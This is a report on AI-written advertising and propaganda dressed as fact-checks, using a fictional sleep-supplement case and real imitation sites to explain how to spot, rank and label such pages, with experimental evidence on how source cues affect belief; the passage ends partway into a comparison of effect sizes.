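# AI-written persuasion in the format of a fact-check: how to recognise it, rank it and label it

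## What a fact-check looks like and why persuaders copy it

A fact-check, as this report uses the word, is an article that tests a public claim against evidence and publishes a verdict with its sources and method. Journalists also use the word for an older practice, in which staff confirm the details of a story before it goes to print and readers never see their work. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) traces that practice to *Time* and *The New Yorker* in the 1920s. Public fact-checks came later. Snopes, a site that investigated online rumours, started in 1995, followed by FactCheck.org in 2003 and PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in 2007. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014, counted 437 active projects in 116 countries in its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026).

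Advertisers publish pages that look like fact-checks in order to sell, campaigns do it to win, and some governments run whole sites that imitate fact-checkers. They all copy the verification format, meaning the outward form of an independent check, with a stated claim, evidence, a verdict and a neutral tone. AI models can now write such a page on request, and other AI systems find and summarise it for people who never visit the site.

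### The parts of a fact-check and the promise behind them

Computer scientists who wanted to automate fact-checking had to spell out its steps. *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018) describes a person who starts from a claim, gathers evidence such as speeches, legislation and published figures, and reasons from it to a verdict. This can take from less than an hour to a few days, depending on the claim.

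ClaimReview, a tagging scheme that lets search engines recognise fact-checks, puts the same parts into machine-readable fields. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* gives the example of a check on the claim that the world is flat. Separate fields hold the claim, the body that made it (an imaginary Square World Society), the body that checked it, and the rating, which is 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, labelled "False". Google also requires publishers who want special treatment in search results to cite primary sources, offer a corrections policy or some way to report errors, and attribute the claim to somebody other than themselves. The last condition is useful because a publisher who may make up the claim can always pick one that is easy to refute.

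The fullest list of what a fact-checker owes the reader comes from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an umbrella body at the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles* it sets 31 criteria, and independent assessors apply them to each organisation that wants to join. A member must:

- set out the evidence that appears to support a claim and the evidence that appears to undermine it;
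- link to its sources, so that a reader could repeat the work;
- check the key elements against more than one named source, unless only one exists;
- publish its method and its corrections policy;
- if it is an independent organisation, list every source of funding that makes up 5% or more of its revenue.

It must also disclose, in the fact-check itself, any commercial relationship that the public might reasonably think could influence the findings. For example, *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, criticises Google, which had just stopped showing the claim and the verdict beside fact-checks in its search results. A note at the end discloses that Google.org funded Full Fact's technical work from 2019 to 2025. The note lets readers see that Full Fact criticised Google despite having a financial reason to go easy on it.

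Few readers will ever repeat a fact-checker's work. Most trust the verdict because they believe the checker looked into the claim and had nothing to gain either way, so the promise of independence matters a great deal. That promise does not guarantee accuracy. Graves and Amazeen report that scholars disagree about how consistently different fact-checkers rate the same claim, that some academic critics accuse fact-checkers of treating matters of interpretation as plain fact, and that a minority of outlets reject rating scales as too simple. An independent checker can be wrong in all these ways, but readers do not have to wonder whether the checker wanted to find the claim false.

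### Advertising in borrowed formats

Readers judge most pages by their authority cues, the features that suggest reliability, such as a logo, a named institution, statistics or a verdict stamp. This is sensible as long as the checking that the cues suggest has been done, but checking takes hours or days, while the cues can be added with almost no effort. When Full Fact signed the IFCN code, it explained in *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles* that more and more partisan groups were calling their work "factchecked" when it was not.

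Long before that, advertisers were using the same technique in native advertising, which is paid content made to match the look of the editorial content around it. In *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*, Amazeen describes native advertisements on news sites as looking like journalists' articles, often down to the typeface, except for a small disclosure label. A disclosure label is the words or symbol that show the audience who paid for, made or controls a piece of content. In an experiment that Amazeen ran with Bart Wojdynski, fewer than one in ten readers recognised a labelled paid article as commercial.

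The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has dealt with such formats since the 1960s. Its 2015 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* reviews the history. The first case was a newspaper column of restaurant write-ups that read like independent reviews. The FTC wanted the word "ADVERTISEMENT" close to the column, and said that some advertisements copy a news article so exactly that even this caption would be meaningless.

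Later cases come closer to the fact-check format. In 1989 the FTC challenged "Consumer Challenge", a television programme whose host promised to find out, with the help of investigative reporters, whether a brand of sunglasses was an innovation or a "consumer rip-off". The programme was an advertisement for the sunglasses, but it had a question, an investigation and a verdict, years before fact-checking websites existed. In 2015 the FTC accused the sellers of a children's supplement of passing off their own website as an independent scientific resource on a health condition.

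Advertisers disguise ads as independent content because, according to the FTC, people who mistake the source give the message more credence and spend time on content they would otherwise have skipped. For the same reason, the FTC treats a misleading format as deceptive even when every claim about the product is true, since the format can still give a false impression of who is speaking.

Advertisements disguised as articles are common on news sites. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined the pages behind 186,000 advertising links, collected from 450 news websites over five months. It looked for problematic advertorials, which are advertisements written as articles that also use deceptive devices such as faked testimonials or hidden disclaimers. About one in three of the news sites served advertisements that led to such pages, and 44% of the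 advertorials dealt with sensitive matters such as health products and supplements. The study excluded paid articles that news outlets publish as part of their own content, so the total amount of disguised advertising on news sites is larger than its count.

### Why a neutral format persuades

The usual explanation starts with *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, in which Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what the audience knows about persuasion. People grow up among advertisements, salespeople and politicians, and they learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it. Friestad and Wright called this persuasion knowledge. In their model, people can also draw on what they know about a message's topic and its sender.

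Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits him. If he takes the remark as an opinion, it is a small compliment and some evidence about the jacket. If he then realises that the assistant works on commission, the same words mean something different to him, and he discounts them. Friestad and Wright saw this change of meaning as the moment when persuasion knowledge starts to work. The customer may then ask a friend, walk out, or buy the jacket anyway. In most later research, though, people who noticed a persuasion attempt trusted the persuader less.

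Readers discount a message only after they notice that it is meant to persuade them. A persuader who fears this discount can make a better argument or keep readers from noticing, and the second is often easier. A banner advertisement triggers readers' persuasion knowledge at once, but a native advertisement, laid out as an article in the newspaper's own typeface, may never do so.

A fact-check probably hides an attempt to persuade better than an ordinary article does. Readers tend to know little about the topic, which is why they want it checked. They also mistake an interested party for a neutral one. And because a fact-check opens with a claim attributed to someone else and invites readers to doubt it, a wary reader can end up suspecting the wrong party. This last point about suspicion is an inference from the model, not an experimental result.

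*Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) finds that the persuasion knowledge model has become more important since 1994. People tend to resist persuasion once they notice it, but there are exceptions. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) showed across four studies that thinking about persuasion can make a persuader more credible when people notice a tactic they regard as trustworthy. Citing evidence is one such tactic. A reader who notices that a company paid for a fact-check may still reason that the company at least brought sources, so a label could leave much of the effect in place.

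### The Noctara case

A fictional example will illustrate the later choices. Noctara, a company that makes sleep supplements, has an AI model write an article headlined "Fact check: Do sleep supplements cause dependence?", which gives the verdict "False". (Noctara has no connection with Noctera, a real supplement advertised in Bonafide's *Five reasons to try Noctera*.)

Every sentence in the article is true, but the article leaves out the only trial that found withdrawal effects. These are symptoms that appear when people stop taking a substance, and they are a classic sign of dependence. A regional news site runs the article under the line "Presented by Noctara", and a chatbot later retrieves it.

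An editor checking the article sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct. Thorne and Vlachos note that people can use true facts to express a bias, and here the fault lies in the step from the facts to the verdict. "False" is a judgement on all the evidence, but the article leaves out one trial, which the IFCN's rule about evidence on both sides would require it to include. That trial might not overturn the verdict, since one trial against many can be a fluke, but a fair checker might have written "Mostly false" or "Little evidence so far". The reader cannot judge which verdict is right, because the party that profits from the answer left the trial out.

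The article also fails in ways that a reader could spot without knowing about the trial. The claim it checks comes from nobody in particular, although Google asks for a claim with a distinct origin. The commercial tie, which the IFCN would want disclosed, appears only as "Presented by Noctara", even though Noctara produced the whole article. FTC staff warn in their guide for businesses that readers may reasonably take such wording to mean that a sponsor funded the content but did not create or influence it.

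The FTC counts statements about a whole category of products as product claims, so Noctara's article on the safety of sleep supplements, which the company sells, would count even though it never mentions Noctara's own pills. FTC staff do accept that some sponsored content is not advertising. Their example is a magazine's list of beautiful holiday spots, paid for by a shoe company, with no shoes in it.

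### Where AI systems come in

An AI system can meet the Noctara article in three roles, and each role comes with different information and different options.

The first is the writer, the model that drafts the article for Noctara. It may know who the client is, what the client sells, and that the client wants the word "False". It can still change the article by adding the missing trial or dropping the words "Fact check", or it can decline the job. But if Noctara supplies the list of studies, the model may never learn that one is missing unless it searches for itself.

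The second role is the ranker or summariser. The chatbot in the Noctara case works as an answer engine, an AI system that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. It retrieves a finished page with tidy sources and a clear verdict from a real newspaper's site. It can only decide how much weight to give the page, whether to look for other evidence, and what to tell the user about the page's origin.

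The label is easy to lose when a chatbot draws on sponsored content for an answer. FTC staff considered an older version of the problem, in which a paid video appears among a search engine's unpaid results under the name of a home improvement show, with no mention of the paint company behind it. They said the advertiser should make sure that the listing discloses the payment. An advertiser can write the title of a search listing, but it has much less control over what a chatbot writes, and the answer may leave out "Presented by Noctara".

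In the third role, the AI system delivers messages that somebody has paid its operator to carry. The payment might buy a marked advertisement beside the answer or a product recommendation within it. The FTC has long held that people expect search results to reflect relevance, not payment, and it treats undisclosed paid ranking as deceptive. Chatbot users plausibly expect the same, perhaps even more strongly, since they get a single answer and have no list of results to compare it with.

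The chatbot that retrieves the Noctara article is a summariser, even if it repeats the company's verdict word for word, because nobody has paid its operator. If Noctara paid for a place in the answer, the chatbot would be a carrier, and its operator would have to make its own disclosure to the user.

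## Telling an independent check from an imitation

Any publisher can copy the verification format, so a reader has to look elsewhere for signs of independence. Six questions help, roughly in this order:

1. Who pays for or controls the publisher?
2. Does that party gain from the verdict?
3. How does the publisher choose which claims to check?
4. Is the evidence complete, and can a reader follow links to it?
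5. Does the verdict follow from the evidence?
6. Does the publisher correct its errors?

The questions that are quickest to answer come first. Finding out who owns a publisher usually takes minutes and helps in judging everything it publishes, while testing the evidence for one verdict can take as long as doing an honest fact-check.

Three real imitations show how the questions work. War on Fakes is a Russian website and Telegram channel that appeared in February 2022, on the eve of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *How ‘War on Fakes’ uses fact-checking to spread pro-Russia propaganda* (Romero, 2022), published by the American fact-checker PolitiFact, reviewed more than 380 of its English "fact-checks" and found them full of falsehoods about the war. The Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), a project of the Russian state news agency TASS and the non-profit ANO Dialog, opened its website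 in April 2025. In November 2019, the press office of Britain's Conservative Party renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK" for one evening, during a televised election debate.

### Who pays for or controls the publisher

The IFCN requires its members to publish biographies of the people who shape their output and to explain who has editorial control. Readers can tell that War on Fakes fails this standard without finding its owner, because its creators name no writers and describe themselves only as "administrators of several Russian non-political Telegram channels".

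Outsiders took longer to learn who ran the site. *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton, 2023) reports that earlier investigators had named the Russian journalist Timofey Vasiliev as its operator, but had not explained exactly how they found the contact details that pointed to him. In 2023 the EU sanctioned ANO Dialog, partly for operating War on Fakes, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). Readers in 2022 had only indirect evidence. When a site's owners are hidden, it helps to look at who promotes its work. For example, Romero counted 29 War on Fakes stories that Russia's defence and foreign ministries had shared on their official Telegram channels between March and July.

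The Russian Embassy in Nepal openly names the GFCN's founders in *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking*, an invitation to join the network. Facta's *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking* quotes Vladimir Tabak, the head of ANO Dialog, telling the founding forum that the project would unite those "who share our views and values". The IFCN admits no organisation whose editorial work a state, a party or a politician controls. The two networks' abbreviations differ by one letter, so a reader who sees a badge should look for the publisher in the IFCN's public list of signatories.

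The Global Fact-checking Network's *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024) differs from the other network's written rules on nearly every question in the procedure.

| | IFCN | Global Fact-checking Network |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sign | Registered organisations that exist to check facts | Any person, blogger, media outlet or organisation |
| State or party control | Forbidden | No rule |
| Funding | Independent members list each source worth 5% or more of revenue | No rule |
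| Choice of claims | By reach and importance, without undue focus on one side | No rule |
| Evidence | Links, primary sources where possible, and evidence on both sides | Information about methods and sources; no rule on contrary evidence |
| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose them in the fact-check | Members settle them jointly, with GFCN management |
| Corrections | Members correct openly and try to reach those who saw the error | Members undo the consequences of errors, with GFCN bodies involved |
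| Enforcement | Independent assessors | Random checks by the GFCN itself |

Rosauro (2025), writing for the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, says that the GFCN sets no criteria for citing sources. This is slightly overstated, since the GFCN's code asks members to give information about their sources, but it sets no standard that a source must meet.

Good rules don't prove that a publisher's fact-checks are independent, because the publisher can ignore them. GFCN signatories promise not to express personal opinions in what they publish. But *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* (Nilsson-Julien) describes a GFCN article that called Russia's seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol "legal" and ended with a note that it reflected its author's personal position.

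The party disclosed its control of factcheckUK in a place where few people would look. DW's *Twitter criticizes Tories for 'fact-check' rebrand* (2019) reports that the account's description during the debate read "Fact Checking Labour from CCHQ", the initials of Conservative Campaign Headquarters. The party's chairman, James Cleverly, said that this made the ownership absolutely clear, but it did so only for people who opened the profile and knew the initials. Someone scrolling past a single post would have seen a new name and a white tick, and an AI system that retrieved only the post's text would have had even less information. Partisan sites that look like local newspapers rely on the same gap between what a page shows and what its owner has technically disclosed.

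Government money does not by itself make a publisher an imitation. The IFCN accepts state-funded members if an assessor finds a clear separation between the funder and the editors. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, criticises the GFCN and is itself publicly funded. Readers can ask whether a publisher has ever reached a verdict that embarrassed its funder, as Full Fact did with Google. Speaking about the GFCN, IFCN director Angie Drobnic Holan told DW that journalists must be free to publish findings that contradict their government.

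### Whether that party gains from the verdict

To find out whether an owner has a stake in a given claim, a reader can imagine the opposite verdict and ask who would lose by it. War on Fakes published 21 articles about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians. The opposite verdicts would have meant that the Russian army had committed a massacre. The sunglasses seller behind "Consumer Challenge", the 1989 programme in the FTC's case, would have lost sales if the programme's reporters had called the sunglasses a rip-off.

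The whole evening's output shows that factcheckUK was an imitation. TheJournal.ie's *Conservative Party criticised over 'misleading' re-brand of Twitter account* reports that every "proven" or "debunked" label the account gave favoured the Conservatives. At the end the account announced a "factcheckUK verdict" that the Conservative leader, Boris Johnson, had won the debate, according to PoliticsHome's *Twitter warns Tories after they rebrand official account as 'FactcheckUK'*. The party was presenting an opinion as a verdict, since nobody can check who won a debate the way they can check a hospital spending figure.

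Sometimes a fact-check is about its own publisher. According to DW, most of a GFCN article on whether ChatGPT is prone to Russian propaganda defends TASS, a founder of the GFCN, and attacks the Norwegian outlet that had questioned the agency's credibility.

An interested party can still be right. The Conservative minister Dominic Raab defended factcheckUK as "instant rebuttal", and parties do rebut each other correctly. A manufacturer may have the best data on its own product. The GFCN's critics have a stake too, since Lupa and Truthmeter.mk, the North Macedonian site that published Anastasovska's *Imitation or disinformation*, both belong to the IFCN. The GFCN calls the accusations against it politically motivated. An interest in the verdict is a reason to check the evidence more closely, and anyone can check Lupa's counts and DW's figures.

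### How the publisher chooses claims

A publisher whose verdicts are all correct can still mislead if it checks only the other side's claims. The IFCN therefore asks members to publish a short statement of how they select claims. If a publisher has no such statement, readers can look at its archive. Rosauro sorted the 60 items on the GFCN's website as of 22 August 2025 and found that only 19 were fact-checks. Another 20 were about the network's own initiatives and reports. Seventeen items attacked the European Union, and the 60 items included at least 95 criticisms of news outlets, fact-checkers and social media platforms.

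Selection also includes choosing which claim to refute. One of the GFCN's first checks, written by an official of ANO Dialog, set out to debunk a supposed assassination attempt on Vladimir Putin, which it linked to a story in the British tabloid *The Sun* about a burning limousine. Rosauro checked the story and found that it had not called the fire an attack. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal*, a 2022 report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes an extreme version, in which Russian outlets debunk "Ukrainian" fakes that Ukraine never spread. A reader can catch this by looking for the original claim, and an honest checker lowers the risk by contacting whoever made it, as the IFCN asks members to do where possible.

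A single page reveals little about how a checker chooses claims, however, and even a full archive is hard to interpret. If a checker finds more false claims on one side, the checker may be biased, or that side may be making more false claims. This problem has fuelled a long dispute about the established fact-checkers.

### The dispute over established fact-checkers

In *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024), Singh, Masud and Chakraborty studied roughly 35,000 articles published between 2018 and 2023 by three American organisations (PolitiFact, Snopes and Check Your Fact) and three Indian ones (Alt News, Boom and OpIndia). They had the language model GPT-3.5 list the politicians and parties in each article and label each one positive, negative or neutral, according to whether the article helped or hurt their image. A politician's or party's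 score is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of labels. A politician with two positive, five negative and three neutral labels would score −0.3.

On a scale where zero is perfectly neutral, the average score was −0.17 in the United States and −0.24 in India. Donald Trump scored −0.48 at both PolitiFact and Check Your Fact, and −0.61 at Snopes. The American checkers were between four and seven times as negative about Republicans as about Democrats. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of the model's labels and put their precision at about 90%, so labelling errors alone probably do not explain gaps this large.

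The main weakness is that Singh and colleagues treat an average score of zero as neutral, assuming that a neutral organisation would praise and criticise politicians equally. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, and an article showing that a politician said something false will usually hurt that politician's image, so one would expect a somewhat negative average even from fair work. The study also has no independent measure of how often each party says false things, so the gap between the American parties could come from the checkers, the parties, or both. Check Your Fact is an offshoot of the conservative site The Daily Caller, and its figures lean the same way as those of the other two, which weakens a simple explanation of left-wing bias. The study did not ask any readers what they thought, although its abstract refers to differences in their perception.

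Rahul Gandhi, India's opposition leader, scored −0.07 at Boom, −0.28 at Alt News and −0.66 at OpIndia. The three sites covered the same man in the same years, so differences in his honesty cannot explain the spread, which must come largely from what each site chose to check and how it wrote about him. OpIndia was also about 34 times as negative about his Congress party as about the ruling BJP. Alt News was slightly more negative about the BJP than about Congress, and Boom was about two and a half times as negative about the BJP as about Congress.

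Accreditation does not remove such differences. *A Graphical Model of the False Information and Fact-Checking Ecosystem*, by Yuan, Altuncu and colleagues, cites an analysis of nearly 118,000 reports by 39 accredited organisations that found differences in political leaning among them. Holan answered in a speech that fact-checkers have faced accusations of bias even when they made every effort to be fair (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Fact-checkers can try to be fair and still differ in political leaning. Singh and colleagues describe the bias as unequal coverage, not untruth. A reader can therefore rely on a well-sourced PolitiFact verdict about one statement, but should be wary of adding up PolitiFact's verdicts to decide which party lies more.

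### Whether the evidence is complete and linked

Following the links is tedious but catches a surprising amount. A GFCN article about the Romanian elections cited the 2024 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, for the claim that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees and only 13% favoured Ukraine's candidacy for the EU. DW looked up the survey and found much higher support. Rosauro reports that GFCN member Alexandre Guerreiro asked the network's critics to identify the publications and state what in them is untrue. This is a fair demand, and DW had met it for this article some months earlier.

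Readers also need to see whether several sources share one origin. In *В GFCN заявили, что европейские СМИ пестрят противоречивыми фейками о России*, a September story on the Russian news site Vesti.ru, Karymova (2026) wrote that European media were spreading contradictory fakes about Russia. The evidence was comments made to TASS by a Romanian blogger, whom the story introduced as a GFCN expert. An AI system that retrieved the Vesti.ru story, the TASS report and the blogger's own GFCN page might count them as three sources, although all three lead back to the same blogger and to the GFCN, a network that TASS helped to found.

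Checking a page's links does not reveal what its publisher left out. Another GFCN article claimed that the family of the financier George Soros had secretly organised the protests against Donald Trump in April 2025, because two of the groups involved had received grants from the Open Society Foundations, which Soros founded. The grants were real, but the article omitted context that DW supplied. A much broader coalition had organised the protests, the two groups had dozens of other funders, and the grants had paid for general work. To find such omissions, a reader has to search beyond the page for evidence against the verdict, which is the slowest part of the procedure. An AI system with a search tool could help most here, provided it looks for contrary evidence and does not simply open the page's links.

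### Whether the verdict follows

Some imitations show true evidence and draw a false conclusion from it. War on Fakes pointed out that a body in Bucha lies in different positions in different news photographs, and concluded that somebody had arranged the corpses to frame Russia. Romero confirms that the position changes. But Ukrainian soldiers were moving bodies off the street because they feared that Russian troops had mined them, and satellite images show bodies lying there since at least 11 March, while Russia still held the town. The Soros article similarly infers from a grant that the donor directed the recipient, which does not follow even from the facts that the article gives.

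Another common fault is to treat the rejection of one source as proof of the opposite. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita had cited a poll by a Kyiv institute against Trump's claim that only 4% of Ukrainians supported President Zelensky. The GFCN dismissed the poll because it was conducted by telephone, and took Trump's side. Rosauro notes that it offered no survey it considered reliable. Even if the poll were worthless, that would not be evidence for the 4% figure.

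Comparing several verdicts from one publisher can reveal contradictions that don't show on a single page. On 8 April 2022 War on Fakes explained the missile strike on the Kramatorsk railway station as a Ukrainian aiming error. A day later it said the Ukrainians had attacked the station on purpose, to stop residents from leaving. Both accounts cleared Russia, but they cannot both be right. A careful propagandist would avoid such contradictions, so their absence is only weak evidence of honesty.

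### Whether the publisher corrects its errors

Every fact-checker makes mistakes. DW's article on the GFCN ends with a dated note correcting a small error, the misnaming of ANO Dialog in an earlier version, so readers can see what changed and when.

War on Fakes, by contrast, falsified the dates on some of its pages, so readers cannot rely on them to reconstruct its record. The site ran on WordPress, which numbers articles in the order editors create them but lets editors enter any publication date. By comparing the numbers with the dates, Heppell and colleagues found that War on Fakes and a related site had backdated many of their translations, in two cases by 136 days. They suspect that the operators translated old articles when a campaign needed them and wanted the translations to look timely.

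The question about corrections is of little use with a new site, which has not had time to make mistakes publicly. A publisher can also easily copy a corrections policy from another site. The best test is to find an error that outsiders have documented and see what the publisher did about it.

### True checks on an imitation site

Imitation sites publish some accurate checks. DFRLab found true or partly true checks alongside the false ones, and Heppell and colleagues describe the articles they collected as a mixture of true and false. The Lithuanian outlet Res Publica concedes that the GFCN's information is "often not necessarily wrong". Accurate items take little effort to produce, and the publisher can point to them when critics complain.

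A few sampled pages that check out are not enough reason for an editor or the developer of a search index to trust a site. It is also a mistake to call a claim false because an imitation site has called it true. When one of these sites seems to be right, it is better to find and cite the underlying document, such as the court record or survey.

### The procedure applied to Noctara

Noctara's article on sleep supplements contains no false sentences, so it passes a test that War on Fakes fails on many pages. It also does well on the question about corrections, because it has no errors to correct.

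The article does badly on the first two questions. Noctara produced it, which a reader could suspect from "Presented by Noctara" and confirm with the newspaper's advertising department, and a verdict of "False" helps sell Noctara's supplements. Noctara could not join the IFCN even if its work were accurate, because it does not exist to check facts and because members must ensure that funders have no influence over their conclusions. The choice of claim is also suspicious, because Noctara picked the question about its products that it most needed to answer reassuringly.

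A reader who checks only the article's reasoning will find no fault, because the verdict follows from the studies it cites. Searching trial registries or medical reviews for contrary evidence would turn up the trial the article leaves out.

The page is an advertisement rather than misinformation, and a classifier trained to spot false statements would not flag it. If Noctara added the missing trial and softened the verdict, the page would still be an advertisement, but a reader who kept the company's interest in mind could then use it as a starting point for finding the studies.

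## How much an authoritative look adds to belief

Suppose 10,000 people read Noctara's article and many of them conclude that sleep supplements carry no risk of dependence. Some will believe this because the studies in the article support it, some because a real newspaper ran the article, and some because the article looks like a fact-check. Anyone deciding how to reduce the harm needs a rough idea of how much each of these adds. If the look accounts for most of the belief, dropping the words "Fact check" would remove most of the harm. If the evidence and the verdict account for most of it, the article would have to include the trial it left out, whatever its headline.

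### A trusted name on a false message

In 2018 a video with BBC graphics, reporting a nuclear war between Russia and NATO, spread so fast on WhatsApp that the BBC had to publish a clarification. A company had made it to see how its clients would react to a disaster. The viral clips left out the original's notice that it was fiction. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) recount the episode in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* and measure how the BBC's name affects belief in a false message.

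In May and June 2023 they showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of a chat in which somebody had shared a short news item, about either climate change or new voter ID laws. Chance decided whether the item was true or false, and whether it carried the BBC News logo and a link or no source at all. Participants rated it from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"), with 2 for "not sure". The average ratings were:

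| | Credited to BBC News | No source |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| False message | 1.89 | 1.65 |

The BBC's name raised a message's rating by about 0.2 points on average, and being true raised it by 0.16. A false message with the logo was rated about as high as a true message without it. A shift of 0.2 is equivalent to one reader in five moving up a step, say from "not sure" to "probably true", while the other four stay where they are.

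Vaccari and colleagues write that the logo disrupted people's discernment, the gap between their belief in true items and their belief in false ones. Their figures support a weaker claim, that the logo raised belief in both true and false messages. The gap was 0.19 points without a source and 0.13 with the BBC's name, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was small to begin with, perhaps because the items were hard. The false climate message predicted that a natural solar cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true one gave a figure of 0.1 to 0.2°C. Few people could know which number is right. Noctara's readers are in a similar position because they can't tell from the page that a trial is missing.

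People who saw the logo were also less inclined to ask the sender for more information. The effect on sharing was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the logo explained 1% or less of the variation in any answer. Since 61% of the British public trusted the BBC that year, a regional news site would presumably add less to an article's credibility.

### Invented statistics in a formal tone

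A persuader who cannot cite a famous name can still imitate scientific writing. Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, tested this on 900 adults in Singapore in January 2024. Participants read a false health claim about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified (GM) food, written either in plain language with no evidence or in a formal tone with a structured argument, fabricated statistics and a table of results. A comparison group instead read about the rules of baseball.

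Readers rated the scientific-looking version 0.09 more credible on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 38% of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary (Cohen's *d* = 0.38). If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the scientific-looking version found it more credible than about 65% of the plain version's readers found theirs. The scientific-looking false claims scored about the same as the baseball text, while the plain ones scored well below it.

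Some participants also saw a closing paragraph, with capital letters and exclamation marks, alleging that the media and big pharma were censoring these facts. The formal version lost most of its advantage over the plain one when this paragraph followed it, although Kuru and Zhang had expected the paragraph to help. A persuader who keeps to the calm tone that the fact-check format requires avoids this loss.

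In this experiment, the vaccine messages produced most of the gain in credibility but changed neither people's sense of the vaccines' risk nor their intention to get vaccinated. People who read the formal version of the GM food message saw more risk in the food and were less willing to eat it than the baseball readers. Kuru and Zhang suggest Singapore's high trust in institutions as one explanation for the weak effects. Most people there had also probably made up their minds about vaccination by 2024. Fewer shoppers have a settled view of sleep supplements, so their choices may be easier to change, although that is a guess.

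The experiment cannot show which feature mattered, because tone, structure and numbers always appeared together. The numbers also make it hard to isolate the effect of appearance, because readers who are persuaded by statistics are responding to what would be good evidence if it were real. Some of the 0.38 therefore comes from false content rather than the look of the page.

### Verdicts from unknown and partisan checkers

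In a separate line of research on fact-checks themselves, the content is honest and researchers vary the name at the top. *When are Fact-Checks Effective?* (van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment, run in 16 European countries in the spring of 2022. Participants read an invented news article in which a radical right party claimed that asylum requests in Europe had risen dramatically in 2020, although they had actually fallen slightly. Most participants then read a fact-check with figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Half of these people saw it attributed to their national public broadcaster, and the other half to "EuroFacts", a made-up organisation.

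Among the 13,347 people in the analysis, those who read a fact-check scored about 1.3 points lower on a five-point scale of belief in the claim. Fact-checks from the broadcaster and EuroFacts were about equally effective, and the 0.03-point difference could easily be chance. EuroFacts had no staff, history or reputation, but a plausible name with official figures underneath was enough to persuade readers. Trust in the broadcaster made a difference only at the extremes. People who distrusted it responded better to EuroFacts, and the 11% who trusted it completely responded slightly better to the broadcaster. Afterwards, 79% remembered the verdict and 64% remembered who had issued it.

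The figure of 1.3 points is probably too high for fact-checks in general. Participants were asked whether asylum requests had gone up or down right after they saw a page that gave the answer, so the question partly tested whether they had read the page. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a research summary by the fact-checker Maldita.es, which has an obvious interest in the subject, cites a smaller average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, from simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

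Belief in claims about causes seems harder to shift. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,841 British adults during the 2017 general election. The claim tested was that EU migrants had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. According to the fact-check, which was adapted from one by Full Fact, immigration did add costs, but other pressures added far more. One group saw the fact-check credited to an independent fact-checking organisation, another to the left-leaning *Guardian*, and a third to the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*.

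Corrections from the three sources moved belief in the right direction by 0.19, 0.28 and 0.30 points respectively on a five-point scale, and the differences between them were not significant. But people who had voted to leave the EU tended to resist the correction when it carried *The Guardian*'s name. All three effects had vanished by a follow-up survey about two weeks later. "Do sleep supplements cause dependence?" is also a question about causes, so these results may be a better guide to Noctara's article than the figures on asylum requests.

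Newspapers with a political leaning still have editors and a reputation to protect. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) went further in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* by telling people that the fact-checker was biased. They invented a liberal-leaning "Blue Fact-Checker", which often called conservative politicians' statements false, and a "Red Fact-Checker" that did the reverse. The 216 American participants had to show they understood the bias before they could continue.

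Readers rated false headlines 3.31 on a seven-point accuracy scale with no checker, 2.34 with a checker from their own side, and 2.31 with one from the opposing side. When the opposing side's checker rejected a false headline that suited the reader's politics, the rating fell from 4.24 to 2.81, even though readers knew that this checker was inclined to reject such headlines. The study had no neutral checker for comparison, so it can't show whether knowing about the bias weakened the effect.

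Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that credited corrections of Donald Trump's statements to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan fact-checking website. The source mattered little except among Republicans who did not support Trump. *More Than Just Warnings* (2025), a study of credibility labels on social media, likewise found that the issuer of a label had minimal influence on opinions, though it affected how informative people found the label.

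### Verdicts that are wrong

The verdicts in these experiments were correct, which may explain part of their effect on belief. Two further studies examined the effect of incorrect verdicts.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which the researchers publicly registered their plan beforehand. People saw political headlines with fact-checks by a language model that identified 90% of the false headlines. When the model wrongly marked a true headline as false, people believed that headline less. Current models make fewer such errors, but the result concerns how readers respond to an error.

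Wang and Huang (2021), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, ran a survey experiment in China on official denials. People believed a news item less after the authorities, an interested party, declared it fake. When the item turned out to be real, they stopped believing the denial, trusted a similar later denial less, and became less satisfied with the government. Noctara runs less risk of such a reversal because its article contains no false sentence for a journalist to expose.

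### The sizes side by side

The studies use different scales. One crude way to compare them is to divide each average change by the range of its scale.

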